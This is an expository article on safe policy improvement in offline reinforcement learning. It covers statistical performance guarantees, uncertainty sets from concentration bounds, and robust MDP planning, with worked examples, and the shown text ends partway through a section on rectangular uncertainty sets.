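# Safe reinforcement learning with high-probability performance guarantees: from robust Markov decision processes to offline deep methods

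## What is guaranteed, and from what data

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. The task is to compute a new decision rule that is very probably no worse than the existing one, using only a record of what happened under the existing rule. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the usual setting. A company, a hospital or an investor has a batch of data generated by its current strategy, and the manager will not deploy an untested replacement without some assurance of how it compares.

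In most reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from the results, many of which are bad at first. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that this approach is difficult to use in clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems. People are part of the environment there, accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and the early mistakes would affect real patients and students. Offline reinforcement learning (also called batch reinforcement learning) instead learns only from a fixed set of recorded interactions, which can come from logging a system's normal operation. The drawback is that nobody can observe how the new decision rule performs until it is in use. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that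 in crop management or clinical tests it may take years to learn whether an update was good, and a bad one can stay in force all that time.

### States, actions and a baseline

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ. At each step the process is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward, and the process moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. Because of this last condition, the Markov property, every logged instance of taking a in s can be used as another sample from the same next-state distribution, whatever came before it.

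A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its performance ρ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from the start:

ρ(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now. The expectation averages over all the randomness in the process, so ρ is a long-run average over many episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). The return from any single episode can be far from ρ.

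The baseline policy π_b is the one already in use, and it usually produced the data. The data are a list of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The estimated model is the MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are the frequencies and averages seen in the data. If an action was taken 40 times in one state and led to a particular next state 30 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.75. The true MDP, M*, is unknown.

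Later sections reuse the following small example. A service picks one of three settings at the start of each episode, and the episode ends in success (reward 1) or failure (reward 0). This is an MDP with one state and one step, so discounting has no effect and performance is the success rate. The log contains 3,000 episodes.

| Setting | Probability under the baseline | Episodes | Successes | Estimated success rate |
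|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.39 | 1,170 | 936 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.01 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |

The baseline's estimated performance is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.39 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.741. The estimate for always picking B is much higher, at 0.90, but it is based on 30 episodes.

### The guarantee and its two readings

An algorithm for safe policy improvement takes in the data and the baseline and returns a policy π such that

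P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Both performances are the true ones, in M*. ζ is the allowed loss of performance against the baseline, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the service accepts a 5% risk that its success rate ends up more than two percentage points below the old one. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe only if it is no worse than the baseline, which amounts to ζ = 0. Most later papers allow a positive ζ, including *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026). Despite the name, the inequality does not require any improvement. An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies it, so the interesting question is how much a method can gain while still satisfying it.

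The formula also doesn't specify what the probability is over. Petrik and Russell (2019) define two readings in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the dataset is random. If the baseline were run repeatedly and the algorithm computed a policy from each new log, at most a fraction δ of the logs could lead to a policy more than ζ worse than the baseline, whatever the true model is. In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed and the model is random. The analyst updates a prior distribution over models using the data, and the models in which the new policy is more than ζ worse than the baseline may have a total posterior probability of at most δ.

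The Bayesian version goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Their percentile criterion asks for the policy π with the highest performance floor y that the posterior supports at the chosen confidence:

maximise y over π and y, subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ(π, M) is the performance of π in a model M drawn from the posterior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) explains that the criterion maximises the worst-case return at δ = 0 and the median return at δ = 0.5. In practice, people choose something like 0.05. The optimisation is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist, and much of the later work develops tractable substitutes. Laroche and colleagues replace the fixed floor y with ρ(π_b, M) − ζ, so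 that the floor in each model depends on the old policy's performance there. Among the policies that satisfy this criterion, they look for the one with the highest expected performance.

The Bayesian and frequentist readings can give different answers on whether to switch to B. Under a flat prior, which treats every success rate for B as equally likely beforehand, 27 successes in 30 episodes give a posterior probability of about 2% that B is worse than the baseline. A Bayesian with that prior could therefore switch to B at δ = 0.05. The frequentist guarantee concerns how often a procedure fails over repeated logs. If B's true rate is 0.70 and A's and C's are exactly as estimated, the baseline earns 0.739. Someone who repeatedly drew fresh logs of 3,000 episodes and adopted whichever setting looked best would adopt B in about 12% of them, each time earning 0.039 less than the baseline. For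 any ζ below 0.039, that procedure breaks a 5% guarantee.

Both calculations are valid. The Bayesian one concerns this policy given this log, and it is only as reliable as its prior. Under a flat prior, rates of 0.95 and 0.75 are equally plausible, even though the two well-measured settings came in at 0.70 and 0.80. The frequentist one concerns the procedure and needs no prior, but the procedure has to work for every possible true model, including unlucky ones like this. Behzadian and colleagues write that without a good prior, a frequentist guarantee may need an excessive number of samples to be useful.

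The literature does not always distinguish Bayesian guarantees from frequentist ones. Laroche and colleagues write their criterion in Bayesian form and describe their bounds as Bayesian. But the error term they compute from the counts has essentially the same form as one that Petrik and Russell use for a guarantee over repeated datasets with the true model held fixed. It therefore seems safer to read Laroche and colleagues' theorem as frequentist.

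### What "unsafe" means

In this line of work, a policy is unsafe if its average return is lower than the baseline's, or lower by more than ζ when the guarantee allows that much slack. The guarantee doesn't cover any of the several other meanings of "unsafe" in reinforcement learning.

One of these concerns the luck of a single episode. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a fixed policy's return. If the policy is run several times in one known MDP, the return varies because the transitions and rewards are random, which the survey calls internal uncertainty. If several MDPs are drawn from the posterior and the policy is run many times in each, the average return varies from one MDP to another. This is parametric uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true model. Safe policy improvement deals only with parametric uncertainty,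 so a policy that always picks setting C can be safe in the sense of the formula even though C fails in roughly one episode in five. Even a catastrophic failure affects the formula only through the average return.

The other common meaning of "safe" is a limit on costs or on visits to dangerous states. Galesloot and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only of approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe, so if the baseline often enters dangerous states, the new policy may too.

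### Why the best-looking policy fails

The obvious way to use a log is to estimate a model from it, treat that model as the truth, and compute the model's optimal policy. Jiang and Xie call this certainty equivalence, and Laroche and colleagues call it Basic RL. In the three-setting service, this method picks B every time.

Suppose B were no better than the baseline, with a true success rate of 0.74. Thirty episodes would still produce 27 or more successes about 3% of the time. That may be tolerable for one action, but a planner searches everything in the model and takes the maximum, so it will find any setting that looks this good by chance. With a hundred rarely tried settings, each with a true rate of 0.74 and 30 episodes on record, the chance that at least one shows 27 or more successes is about 95%.

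*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) calls this effect spurious correlation. Although each action's estimated reward is right on average, the estimate for the chosen action is biased because the choice and the error come from the same data. If all actions are truly worth zero and the noise is Gaussian, the highest estimated value is the largest of a set of random errors, each with variance 1/N(a), where N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the data. An action that appears only once can therefore have the highest estimate just because its error is large.

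Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can fail even when most of the data comes from the best action. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a one-state example in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and every other action gives 1 or 0, with mean 1/4. The log consists almost entirely of the best action. If another action was tried only once and happened to give 1, its estimated value is 1, so the greedy choice picks it and gets half the best action's expected reward. The paper proves that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem in which each draw records the best action with probability at least 90%, but greedy choice still has an expected loss of almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

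*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that ordinary MDPs resemble these problems with many actions and lopsided data. Its own example, which the paper concedes looks contrived, has one state and 1,000 actions. The greedy choice there almost certainly misses the best action, because the chance that no inferior action shows a perfect record is 4 × 10⁻⁵. Choosing among actions in a one-state problem is like choosing among whole policies in a problem with many states, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. A grid of 25 cells with four moves in each has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵, and some of them will look good by luck. The analogy is rough, since policies that share most of their actions also share most of their errors, but the argument still seems broadly right because planners do exploit faulty simulators.

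Petrik and colleagues arrive at the same weakness from the theory of model error. Let e(s, a) bound the distance between the estimated and the true transition probabilities of a state-action pair, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. They prove that the optimal policy of the estimated model falls short of the truly optimal one by at most

2γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × max e(s, a)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The maximum runs over all pairs, so the worst-measured pair in the whole model sets the bound. With γ = 0.95 the factor in front is 760 R_max, while no two policies can differ by more than 40 R_max in the first place. The bound therefore says nothing unless every single pair has an error below about 0.05. Distances of this kind go up to 2, and a pair with one or two samples may well be near the top of that range. As the paper notes, nothing ensures that the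 resulting policy is safe.

### Measuring the bad runs

An average over experiments can hide all of this. When B's true rate is 0.70, the greedy procedure adopts B in 12% of logs and C, which earns 0.80, in nearly all the others. Its mean performance is about 0.79, above the baseline's 0.739, so a paper that reported only the mean would recommend the greedy procedure.

Laroche and colleagues therefore also report the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance). They generate a random dataset, compute a policy from it, calculate that policy's true performance, and repeat this 100,000 times. The 1%-CVaR is the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs, or 1,000 runs. For the greedy procedure in the service it is 0.70, since every run in the worst 1% adopted B. Each run contributes an expected return, so the measure captures unlucky *datasets*, not unlucky episodes.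 It is suited to benchmarks and can't be computed from a single log, because it requires many fresh datasets and a way to score each policy in the true process.

Their first benchmark is a 5×5 grid with a goal in the far corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Planning in the estimated model beats the baseline on average, but the average does not rise steadily with more data, and the 1%-CVaR is poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. They give the same explanation as above, that the baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains them only once or twice, and the planner relies on those few chance outcomes.

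A second experiment supports that explanation. It uses the same grid and baseline, but the data come from a policy that picks all moves equally often. The erratic behaviour disappears, and plain planning becomes safe by the paper's measure at 100 recorded episodes. So the trouble comes more from how the baseline distributes the data across actions than from the amount of data. This matters in practice because a baseline worth keeping usually avoids some actions.

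The 1%-CVaR measures how bad the worst runs are, while δ limits how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline. A method could return a worse policy in one run out of a hundred, which satisfies a 5% guarantee, and still have a very poor 1%-CVaR. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) measures the frequency directly, as the share of repetitions that return a policy worse than the baseline. Its method keeps that share at or below 0.05 over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

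To do better than the greedy planner, a method has to account for the difference between 30 episodes and 1,800 when choosing a policy. The first step is usually to use the counts to build a set of models that very probably contains the true one. For the service, this set has a narrow range of success rates for A and C and a wide one for B. The next steps are to plan using the whole set and compare the resulting policy with the baseline. The policy can then be tested on data not used in planning. The last step is to check whether the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as the Markov property, hold for the log.

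## Turning counts into a set of possible models

An uncertainty set is a set of MDPs around the estimated model that contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. A planner has to guard against every model in the set, so a smaller set leaves more room for improvement. The methods below shrink the set using the counts alone, the observed variance, or prior knowledge.

### Intervals for the three settings

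In the three-setting service the only unknowns are three success rates, so the set consists of three intervals. Hoeffding's inequality supplies them. In the binomial case, which Devroye (1991) gives for the number of successes, it bounds how far the observed rate p̂ from n independent trials can stray from the true rate p:

P( |p̂ − p| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

All three intervals have to be correct at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If each interval fails with probability at most δ/3, the probability that any of them fails is therefore at most δ. For δ = 0.05, setting the right-hand side to 0.05/3 and solving for t gives a half-width of √(ln(120) / 2n), or about √(2.39/n).

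| Setting | Episodes | Estimated rate | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 0.70 | 0.036 | [0.664, 0.736] |
| C | 1,170 | 0.80 | 0.045 | [0.755, 0.845] |
| B | 30 | 0.90 | 0.282 | [0.618, 1] |

B's interval would run up to 1.18, but a success rate can't exceed 1, so the interval stops there. The uncertainty set contains every combination of three rates, one from each interval. C has a higher rate than A in every combination. B could be the best of the three or the worst, since its interval extends below A's and above C's.

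### The L1 bound

In a model with many states, each state-action pair has a whole distribution over next states. Petrik and colleagues bound the L1 distance between the estimated and the true distribution, which is the sum of the absolute differences used in the previous section. Their radius for a pair is

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where N(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The uncertainty set contains every model whose distribution for each pair lies within e(s, a) of the estimated one.

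The bound comes from a 2003 result by Weissman and colleagues. Petrik and Russell give an elementary derivation:

1. Both distributions sum to 1, so the total overestimate on some next states equals the total underestimate on the others. The L1 distance is therefore twice the largest value of p̂(Q) − p(Q) over all subsets Q of next states.
2. For one fixed Q, p̂(Q) is the share of the N samples that landed in Q, which is just a success rate. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives P( p̂(Q) − p(Q) ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ exp(−Nε²/2).
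3. Nobody knows in advance which subset will come out too high, so the bound has to hold for all of them. There are 2^|S| subsets, and two of them (the empty one and the full one) can't be wrong. By the union bound, the L1 distance reaches ε with probability at most (2^|S| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2).
4. A second union bound covers the |S||A| pairs, each of which may fail with probability δ/(|S||A|). Setting the expression in step 3 equal to that, solving for ε and rounding 2^|S| − 2 up to 2^|S| gives the formula.

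With only two next states, step 3 gives 2 exp(−Nε²/2). This is the two-sided Hoeffding bound again, because the L1 distance is then twice the error in the success rate.

The formula is undefined for a state-action pair that never appears in the log, so that pair gets the maximum radius of 2, which admits every distribution. Pairs with very few samples are also unconstrained. In a 25-state grid with four moves and δ = 0.05, the formula exceeds 2 for any pair with 12 samples or fewer.

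### What the factor 2^|S| costs

The logarithm in that grid is 24.9. The confidence level contributes 3.0 (ln 20), the division over 100 pairs contributes 4.6 (ln 100), and the subsets contribute 17.3 (25 ln 2). Raising the confidence level or covering more pairs adds little because both enter through a logarithm, whereas the subset term grows in proportion to |S| because the number of subsets is 2^|S|.

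With 1,000 samples of a state-action pair, the radius in the grid is 0.22. With the same number of samples in a model with 1,000 states and four actions, the radius is 1.19, more than half the maximum. The logarithm in that case is 704, of which the subsets contribute 693. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of samples per pair needed for a fixed radius grows roughly linearly with the number of states.

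Some of this growth is real. If a pair leads to all 25 cells with equal probability, the L1 error after 1,000 samples averages about 0.12, so a radius of 0.22 is not extravagant. If it leads to just two cells with equal probability, the average error is about 0.025 and the radius is still 0.22. The exponent |S| stands in for the number of next states a pair can actually reach, which Wienhöft and colleagues describe as an over-approximation. Anyone who knows in advance that a move can end in at most five cells may replace 2^25 by 2^5, which cuts the radius to 0.15. (Wienhöft and colleagues also rewrite the whole model so that every step has two outcomes, a method that belongs with the question of how much data a guarantee needs.)

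Knowledge of which transitions are impossible has to come from outside the log. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell shrink the Hoeffding sets by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible. But a next state with a true probability of 1% is missing from 30 samples about 74% of the time, and the shrunken set then excludes the true model. The change is reasonable for giving the older method a fair chance in a comparison, but it is not a safe default.

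The value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state onwards. Knowing how it ranks the states also allows a smaller radius. For example, value never decreases with more stock in inventory problems, or with better health in some medical problems. Petrik and Russell show that when the ranking is known, only about |S| subsets of states matter instead of 2^|S|. In the 1,000-state model, this reduces the logarithm from 704 to 18 and the radius to about a sixth of its size. They concede that the assumption is restrictive and present the result mainly to show how much a better bound could help.

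Without such knowledge, less improvement is possible. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on the Weissman bound when the number of outcomes is at least about 0.8 times the number of samples. The Weissman radius is above 1 in that range, so the better bound mostly tightens sets that are of little use. The paper also restates the original result in full, including a factor that depends on the true distribution. If one next state has a probability of 95%, this factor tightens the bound as much as about 64% more samples would. However, the true distribution is unknown, so the usual formula assumes the least favourable case.

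### Intervals for single transitions

Instead of one radius per pair, each transition probability can have its own interval. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, call the resulting models interval or bounded-parameter MDPs, the second name being that of Givan, Leach and Dean. The union bound now runs over |S|²|A| transitions, and the Hoeffding half-width is

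√( ln( 2|S|²|A| / δ ) / (2N(s, a)) )

The intervals have no 2^|S| term, but errors in different transitions can add up. In the grid with 1,000 samples, the half-width is 0.076, while the L1 ball lets any single probability move by 0.11, so the intervals are tighter for each next state taken alone. But if the samples fall evenly on four next states, the intervals let each of the four lose 0.076, so 0.30 of the probability can move to cells that don't appear in the samples, while the L1 ball lets only 0.11 move in total.

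In the 1,000-state model, by contrast, the intervals allow less probability to shift than the L1 ball does. The half-width rises only to 0.097, so four next states can lose a total probability of 0.39, compared with 0.59 under the L1 ball. Intervals therefore work best in large models where each action leads to few states, and the L1 ball works best when outcomes spread over much of the state space.

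Hoeffding's inequality ignores how variable the outcomes are. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V instead. Maurer and Pontil's version holds for quantities between 0 and 1: with probability at least 1 − α, the true mean exceeds the estimate by at most

√( 2V ln(2/α) / N ) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(N − 1))

and the same holds in the other direction. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, discuss Maurer and Pontil's work as a way to strengthen a safety theorem, and Petrik and Russell expect that a Bernstein inequality would probably tighten their sets too.

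The Bernstein bound doesn't help with the three-setting service. With α = δ/6 for each side of each interval, the half-widths are 0.043 for A, 0.050 for C and 0.625 for B, all wider than Hoeffding's. Success rates of 0.7 and 0.8 have a variance close to the maximum of 0.25, so the first term gains little, and at 30 episodes the second term alone is 0.44. The bound helps with rare transitions when there is plenty of data. For a next state seen in 1% of 10,000 samples, at the same α, the Bernstein half-width is 0.0046 and Hoeffding's is 0.0155. Most transition probabilities in a large model are close to 0, so this case is common wherever the baseline acts often.

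For a plain success rate, a third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is better than either. It uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a bound on it. At the same confidence, it gives [0.696, 0.986] for B and half-widths of about 0.026 for A and 0.028 for C. It needs only a little more computation, so for yes-or-no outcomes there is little reason to use Hoeffding other than its simple formula.

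### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian analyst can build the set from the posterior distribution over models. For each state-action pair, Petrik and Russell draw many transition distributions from the posterior and take their mean as the centre. They then choose the smallest L1 radius that leaves out at most a share δ/(|S||A|) of the draws. With 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, that share is 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 draws are too few to measure it.

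The size of this gain depends on the prior. In an inventory example, Petrik and Russell assume that demand is normally distributed with a known spread and an unknown mean. Every sample then improves the estimate of the mean, which determines all the transition probabilities, so the credible sets are much tighter than the Hoeffding sets. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, they use a flat prior and the gain is slight. Behzadian and colleagues favour hierarchical priors, which let data from one state inform the estimates for others, even when there are far fewer samples than states.

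For a step with two outcomes, a flat prior and counts of k₁ and k₂ give a beta posterior with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1, as Wienhöft and colleagues note. For B, with 27 successes and 3 failures, cutting off a probability of δ/6 at each end leaves the interval [0.705, 0.974]. The baseline's estimated performance of 0.741 is inside this interval, so a planner that guards against the whole interval would reject the switch to B, which was allowed under the same posterior in the previous section. This happens because the union bound reduces the probability cut off at the low end to 0.8%, which is less than the 2% risk that B is worse than the baseline.

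Petrik and Russell argue that sets of this kind are larger than necessary for a more general reason. A set that contains the true model gives valid bounds for every policy and value function at once, but the guarantee only has to cover the policy that the planner returns. For that, the set only needs to include, for each state-action pair, some distribution whose expected next-state value is no higher than the true one, using the returned policy's value function. The set can then exclude the true model and still give a valid lower bound on performance. This works in the Bayesian reading because the data, and therefore the value function computed from them, are fixed, whereas in the frequentist reading the value function varies with the same random data as the estimates.

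The value function and the set depend on each other, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), alternates between them. It builds a small set that is safe for a short list of value functions and plans with that set. If the set is not safe for the resulting value function, RSVF adds that function to the list and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case the algorithm can fall back on the ordinary credible sets.

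One test used a single transition to five states with known values, with 200 simulated datasets and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The lower bounds from the Hoeffding sets and the ordinary credible sets never failed, so both were too cautious. RSVF failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim and a population model with 20 states, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the other safe methods, but it never failed, so even its sets were larger than necessary.

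Later work changes the shape of the set as well as its size. An ordinary L1 ball treats errors on all next states equally, but an error matters more when the state's value is unusually high or low. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) gives the next states different weights and finds that the best shape depends on the value function. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, however, that even credible regions with optimised weights can be suboptimal for Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion.

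### What the bounds assume

The L1 bound requires finitely many states because its 2^|S| term would otherwise be infinite. Grand-Clément (2026) also considers only finite models in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describing them as "the simplest setup where interesting things happen".

The samples of each pair must be independent draws from one distribution. Petrik and colleagues assume that N(s, a) samples are drawn at every pair, but in a real log the baseline and chance determine how often each pair occurs, and the count may depend on earlier outcomes. The Markov property mostly solves this problem. The first n outcomes of a pair are independent draws for any n chosen in advance, so it is enough to divide δ among all possible counts. For the grid and a log of 100,000 transitions, this raises the logarithm from 24.9 to 36.4 and widens the radius by about a fifth.

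Petrik and colleagues treat the reward function as known. If the analyst has to estimate it, each average reward needs an interval too, and Hoeffding's inequality gives one only when the largest and smallest possible rewards are known. Without these limits, a rare, enormous loss missing from the log could make the true average arbitrarily bad.

Finally, the process must not change, either while the log is being collected or afterwards. If B's success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 halfway through a long log, the estimate would be close to 0.75, and a longer log with the same even split would only narrow the interval around 0.75, even though the current rate is 0.6.

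## Planning for the worst model in the set

Each policy has one possible performance for each model in the uncertainty set. A robust planner scores a policy by the lowest of these and looks for the policy with the highest score. This planning problem is a robust MDP. In the three-setting service, the scores for always picking A, B and C are 0.664, 0.618 and 0.755, the lower ends of their intervals. The robust planner therefore picks C, whereas the greedy planner picked B.

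With one state, this only requires comparing three numbers. With many states it is harder, because the worst next-state distribution at one state depends on the values of the other states, which depend on the worst distributions there. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, adapted policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to both the worst and the best case. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities*, allowed any set defined by linear inequalities, which they thought suited statistical confidence limits well. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, published in 2005) estimates that these early methods need at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning.

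### Models made of intervals

*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) identified a special case that takes much less computation to solve. Bounded-parameter MDPs are the interval models of the previous section, but they also allow an interval for each reward. Such a model represents the set of all ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards lie inside the intervals. For each state and action, the lower ends of the probability intervals must add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1, since otherwise no distribution would fit.

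Givan and colleagues wanted intervals partly to handle uncertain parameters, including those with no available prior distribution, and partly to shrink very large models whose parameters are known exactly. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, too many for ordinary planning. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997, posted online in 2013) groups states that behave almost alike into blocks and plans with the blocks. If one state in a block moves to a neighbouring block with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.34, the block gets the interval [0.30, 0.34]. An averaged probability would produce a value that is neither a lower nor an upper bound for the original states, whereas the bounds from the intervals hold for every state in the block. Wider intervals allow larger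 blocks, so the user can trade accuracy for speed. Dean and colleagues report substantial reductions in model size, but only on toy problems, and concede that these results are "of questionable value".

The planner's bounds are certain to hold if the intervals are correct. The guarantee becomes probabilistic only when the intervals come from data. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes methods that bound every transition probability from samples and then solve the resulting interval model. Everything the planner derives from those intervals is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

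### Finding the worst case by sorting

For a given policy, each state has a lowest and a highest value over all the models in the set. Givan and colleagues call the function that assigns each state this pair of numbers an interval value function. They proved, as Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) recount in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, that a single model gives the lowest value at every state at once. Likewise, a single model gives the highest value at every state.

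The worst model is easy to find once the states are ranked by value, because it shifts as much probability as the intervals allow towards low-ranking states. The true ranking isn't known in advance, so interval value iteration ranks the states by its current value estimates. It finds the worst model for that ranking, updates every state's value once in that model, then ranks the states again and repeats.

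Suppose an action can lead to three states with current values of 10, 5 and 0, and their probability intervals are [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4]. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) write out the procedure for finding the worst distribution in *IntervalMDP.jl*, which describes a software package for interval models:

1. Give every successor its lower bound. This uses 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4 to hand out.
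2. Start with the lowest-valued successor. The state worth 0 can take another 0.3 before it reaches its upper bound of 0.4, which leaves 0.1.
3. Move up the ranking until nothing is left. The state worth 5 takes the last 0.1 and ends at 0.4, while the state worth 10 stays at 0.2.

For the best case, the planner hands out the same 0.4 in the opposite order.

| Successor's value | Interval | Worst-case probability | Best-case probability |
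|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 4 | 7 |

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the action is worth between 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 and 1 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.65. The worst distribution depends only on how the successors rank by value, so the probabilities in the table would be the same if the best successor were worth 100 instead of 10.

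The planner also needs a rule for comparing intervals. Suppose another action in the same state is worth between 4 and 9. The pessimistic criterion ranks actions by their lower ends and uses upper ends only to break ties, so it selects the action worth [4.8, 7.65]. The optimistic criterion ranks actions by their upper ends and selects the other action. Safe policy improvement uses the pessimistic criterion to choose a new policy, but the upper ends still matter because they show how good the baseline might be.

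Dean and colleagues state that the pessimistic policy earns at least its lower bound in every model in the set, and that no other policy has a higher lower bound. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), the journal version, shows that the number of iterations is polynomial for a fixed discount factor γ. Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 90 iterations reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. This argument fails without discounting, and Wu and Koutsoukos give a different one for maximising the probability of reaching a target state.

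Interval value iteration is still used, mostly to check the reliability of engineered systems. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies a version that keeps a lower and an upper value for every state. Mathiesen and colleagues sort the states and assign the probabilities in parallel on a graphics processor. Their largest benchmark took 30 seconds, compared with 1,235 and 6,865 seconds for two older tools, and their models have up to tens of millions of transitions. Computing time therefore rarely prevents planning with intervals.

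### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) extended worst-case planning to sets of other shapes. Let P(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the data allow for action a in state s. The highest worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

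If each P(s, a) contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. If each P(s, a) is defined by intervals, the sorting step above computes the inner minimum. As in ordinary planning, the planner starts from any guess for v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Iyengar proves that some optimal worst-case policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

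Most of the computing time depends on the inner minimum. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for sets built from likelihood regions or entropy bounds, robust planning takes barely longer than ordinary planning. In their path-planning example, the robust route had a much shorter worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even with only a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty.

The inner minimum is also simple for the L1 sets of the previous section, where a radius of e allows a total probability of up to e/2 to move between states. In the worst case, e/2 is taken from the successors in order of value, highest first, and added to the lowest-valued one. Suppose three successors have values of 10, 5 and 0 and estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimated expected value is 6. With e = 0.3, a probability of 0.15 moves from the state with value 10 to the state with value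 0, and the expected value drops to 4.5. With e = 1, all 0.4 moves from the state with value 10 and 0.1 from the state with value 5, and the expected value drops to 1.5.

The worst model can send probability to the lowest-valued state even if no sampled transition has ever led there. Suppose one cell of the 25-cell grid is a trap with no reward and no exit, every other cell gives a reward of 1 per step, and no move into the trap appears in 1,000 samples of each state-action pair. With γ = 0.95, each of the other cells has an estimated value of 20. The L1 radius is 0.22, so the worst model sends 11% of the probability into the trap at every step, which reduces the value to 6.4. An exact binomial limit at the same confidence would allow at most 0.8% per step and give a value of about 17.5, so most of the drop comes from the shape of the L1 set rather than from the data.

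### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the worst case over the set only if some model in the set combines all these minima. A set is (s, a)-rectangular if any allowed distribution for one state-action pair can occur together with any allowed distribution for every other pair. Iyengar describes this as a form of independence, in which the choice of a distribution at one point does not limit later choices. His proof uses this independence to split the minimum over the whole model into a minimum over the next step and, nested inside it, a minimum over everything afterwards.

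Without this property, the equation can give a value that no model in the set produces. Suppose an episode must pass two stages, and an experienced technician works at one of them, but nobody knows which. The stage with the technician succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. Either way, the episode succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A planner working backwards takes the worst rate for the second stage, 0.5, and then for the first, also 0.5, and arrives at 0.25.

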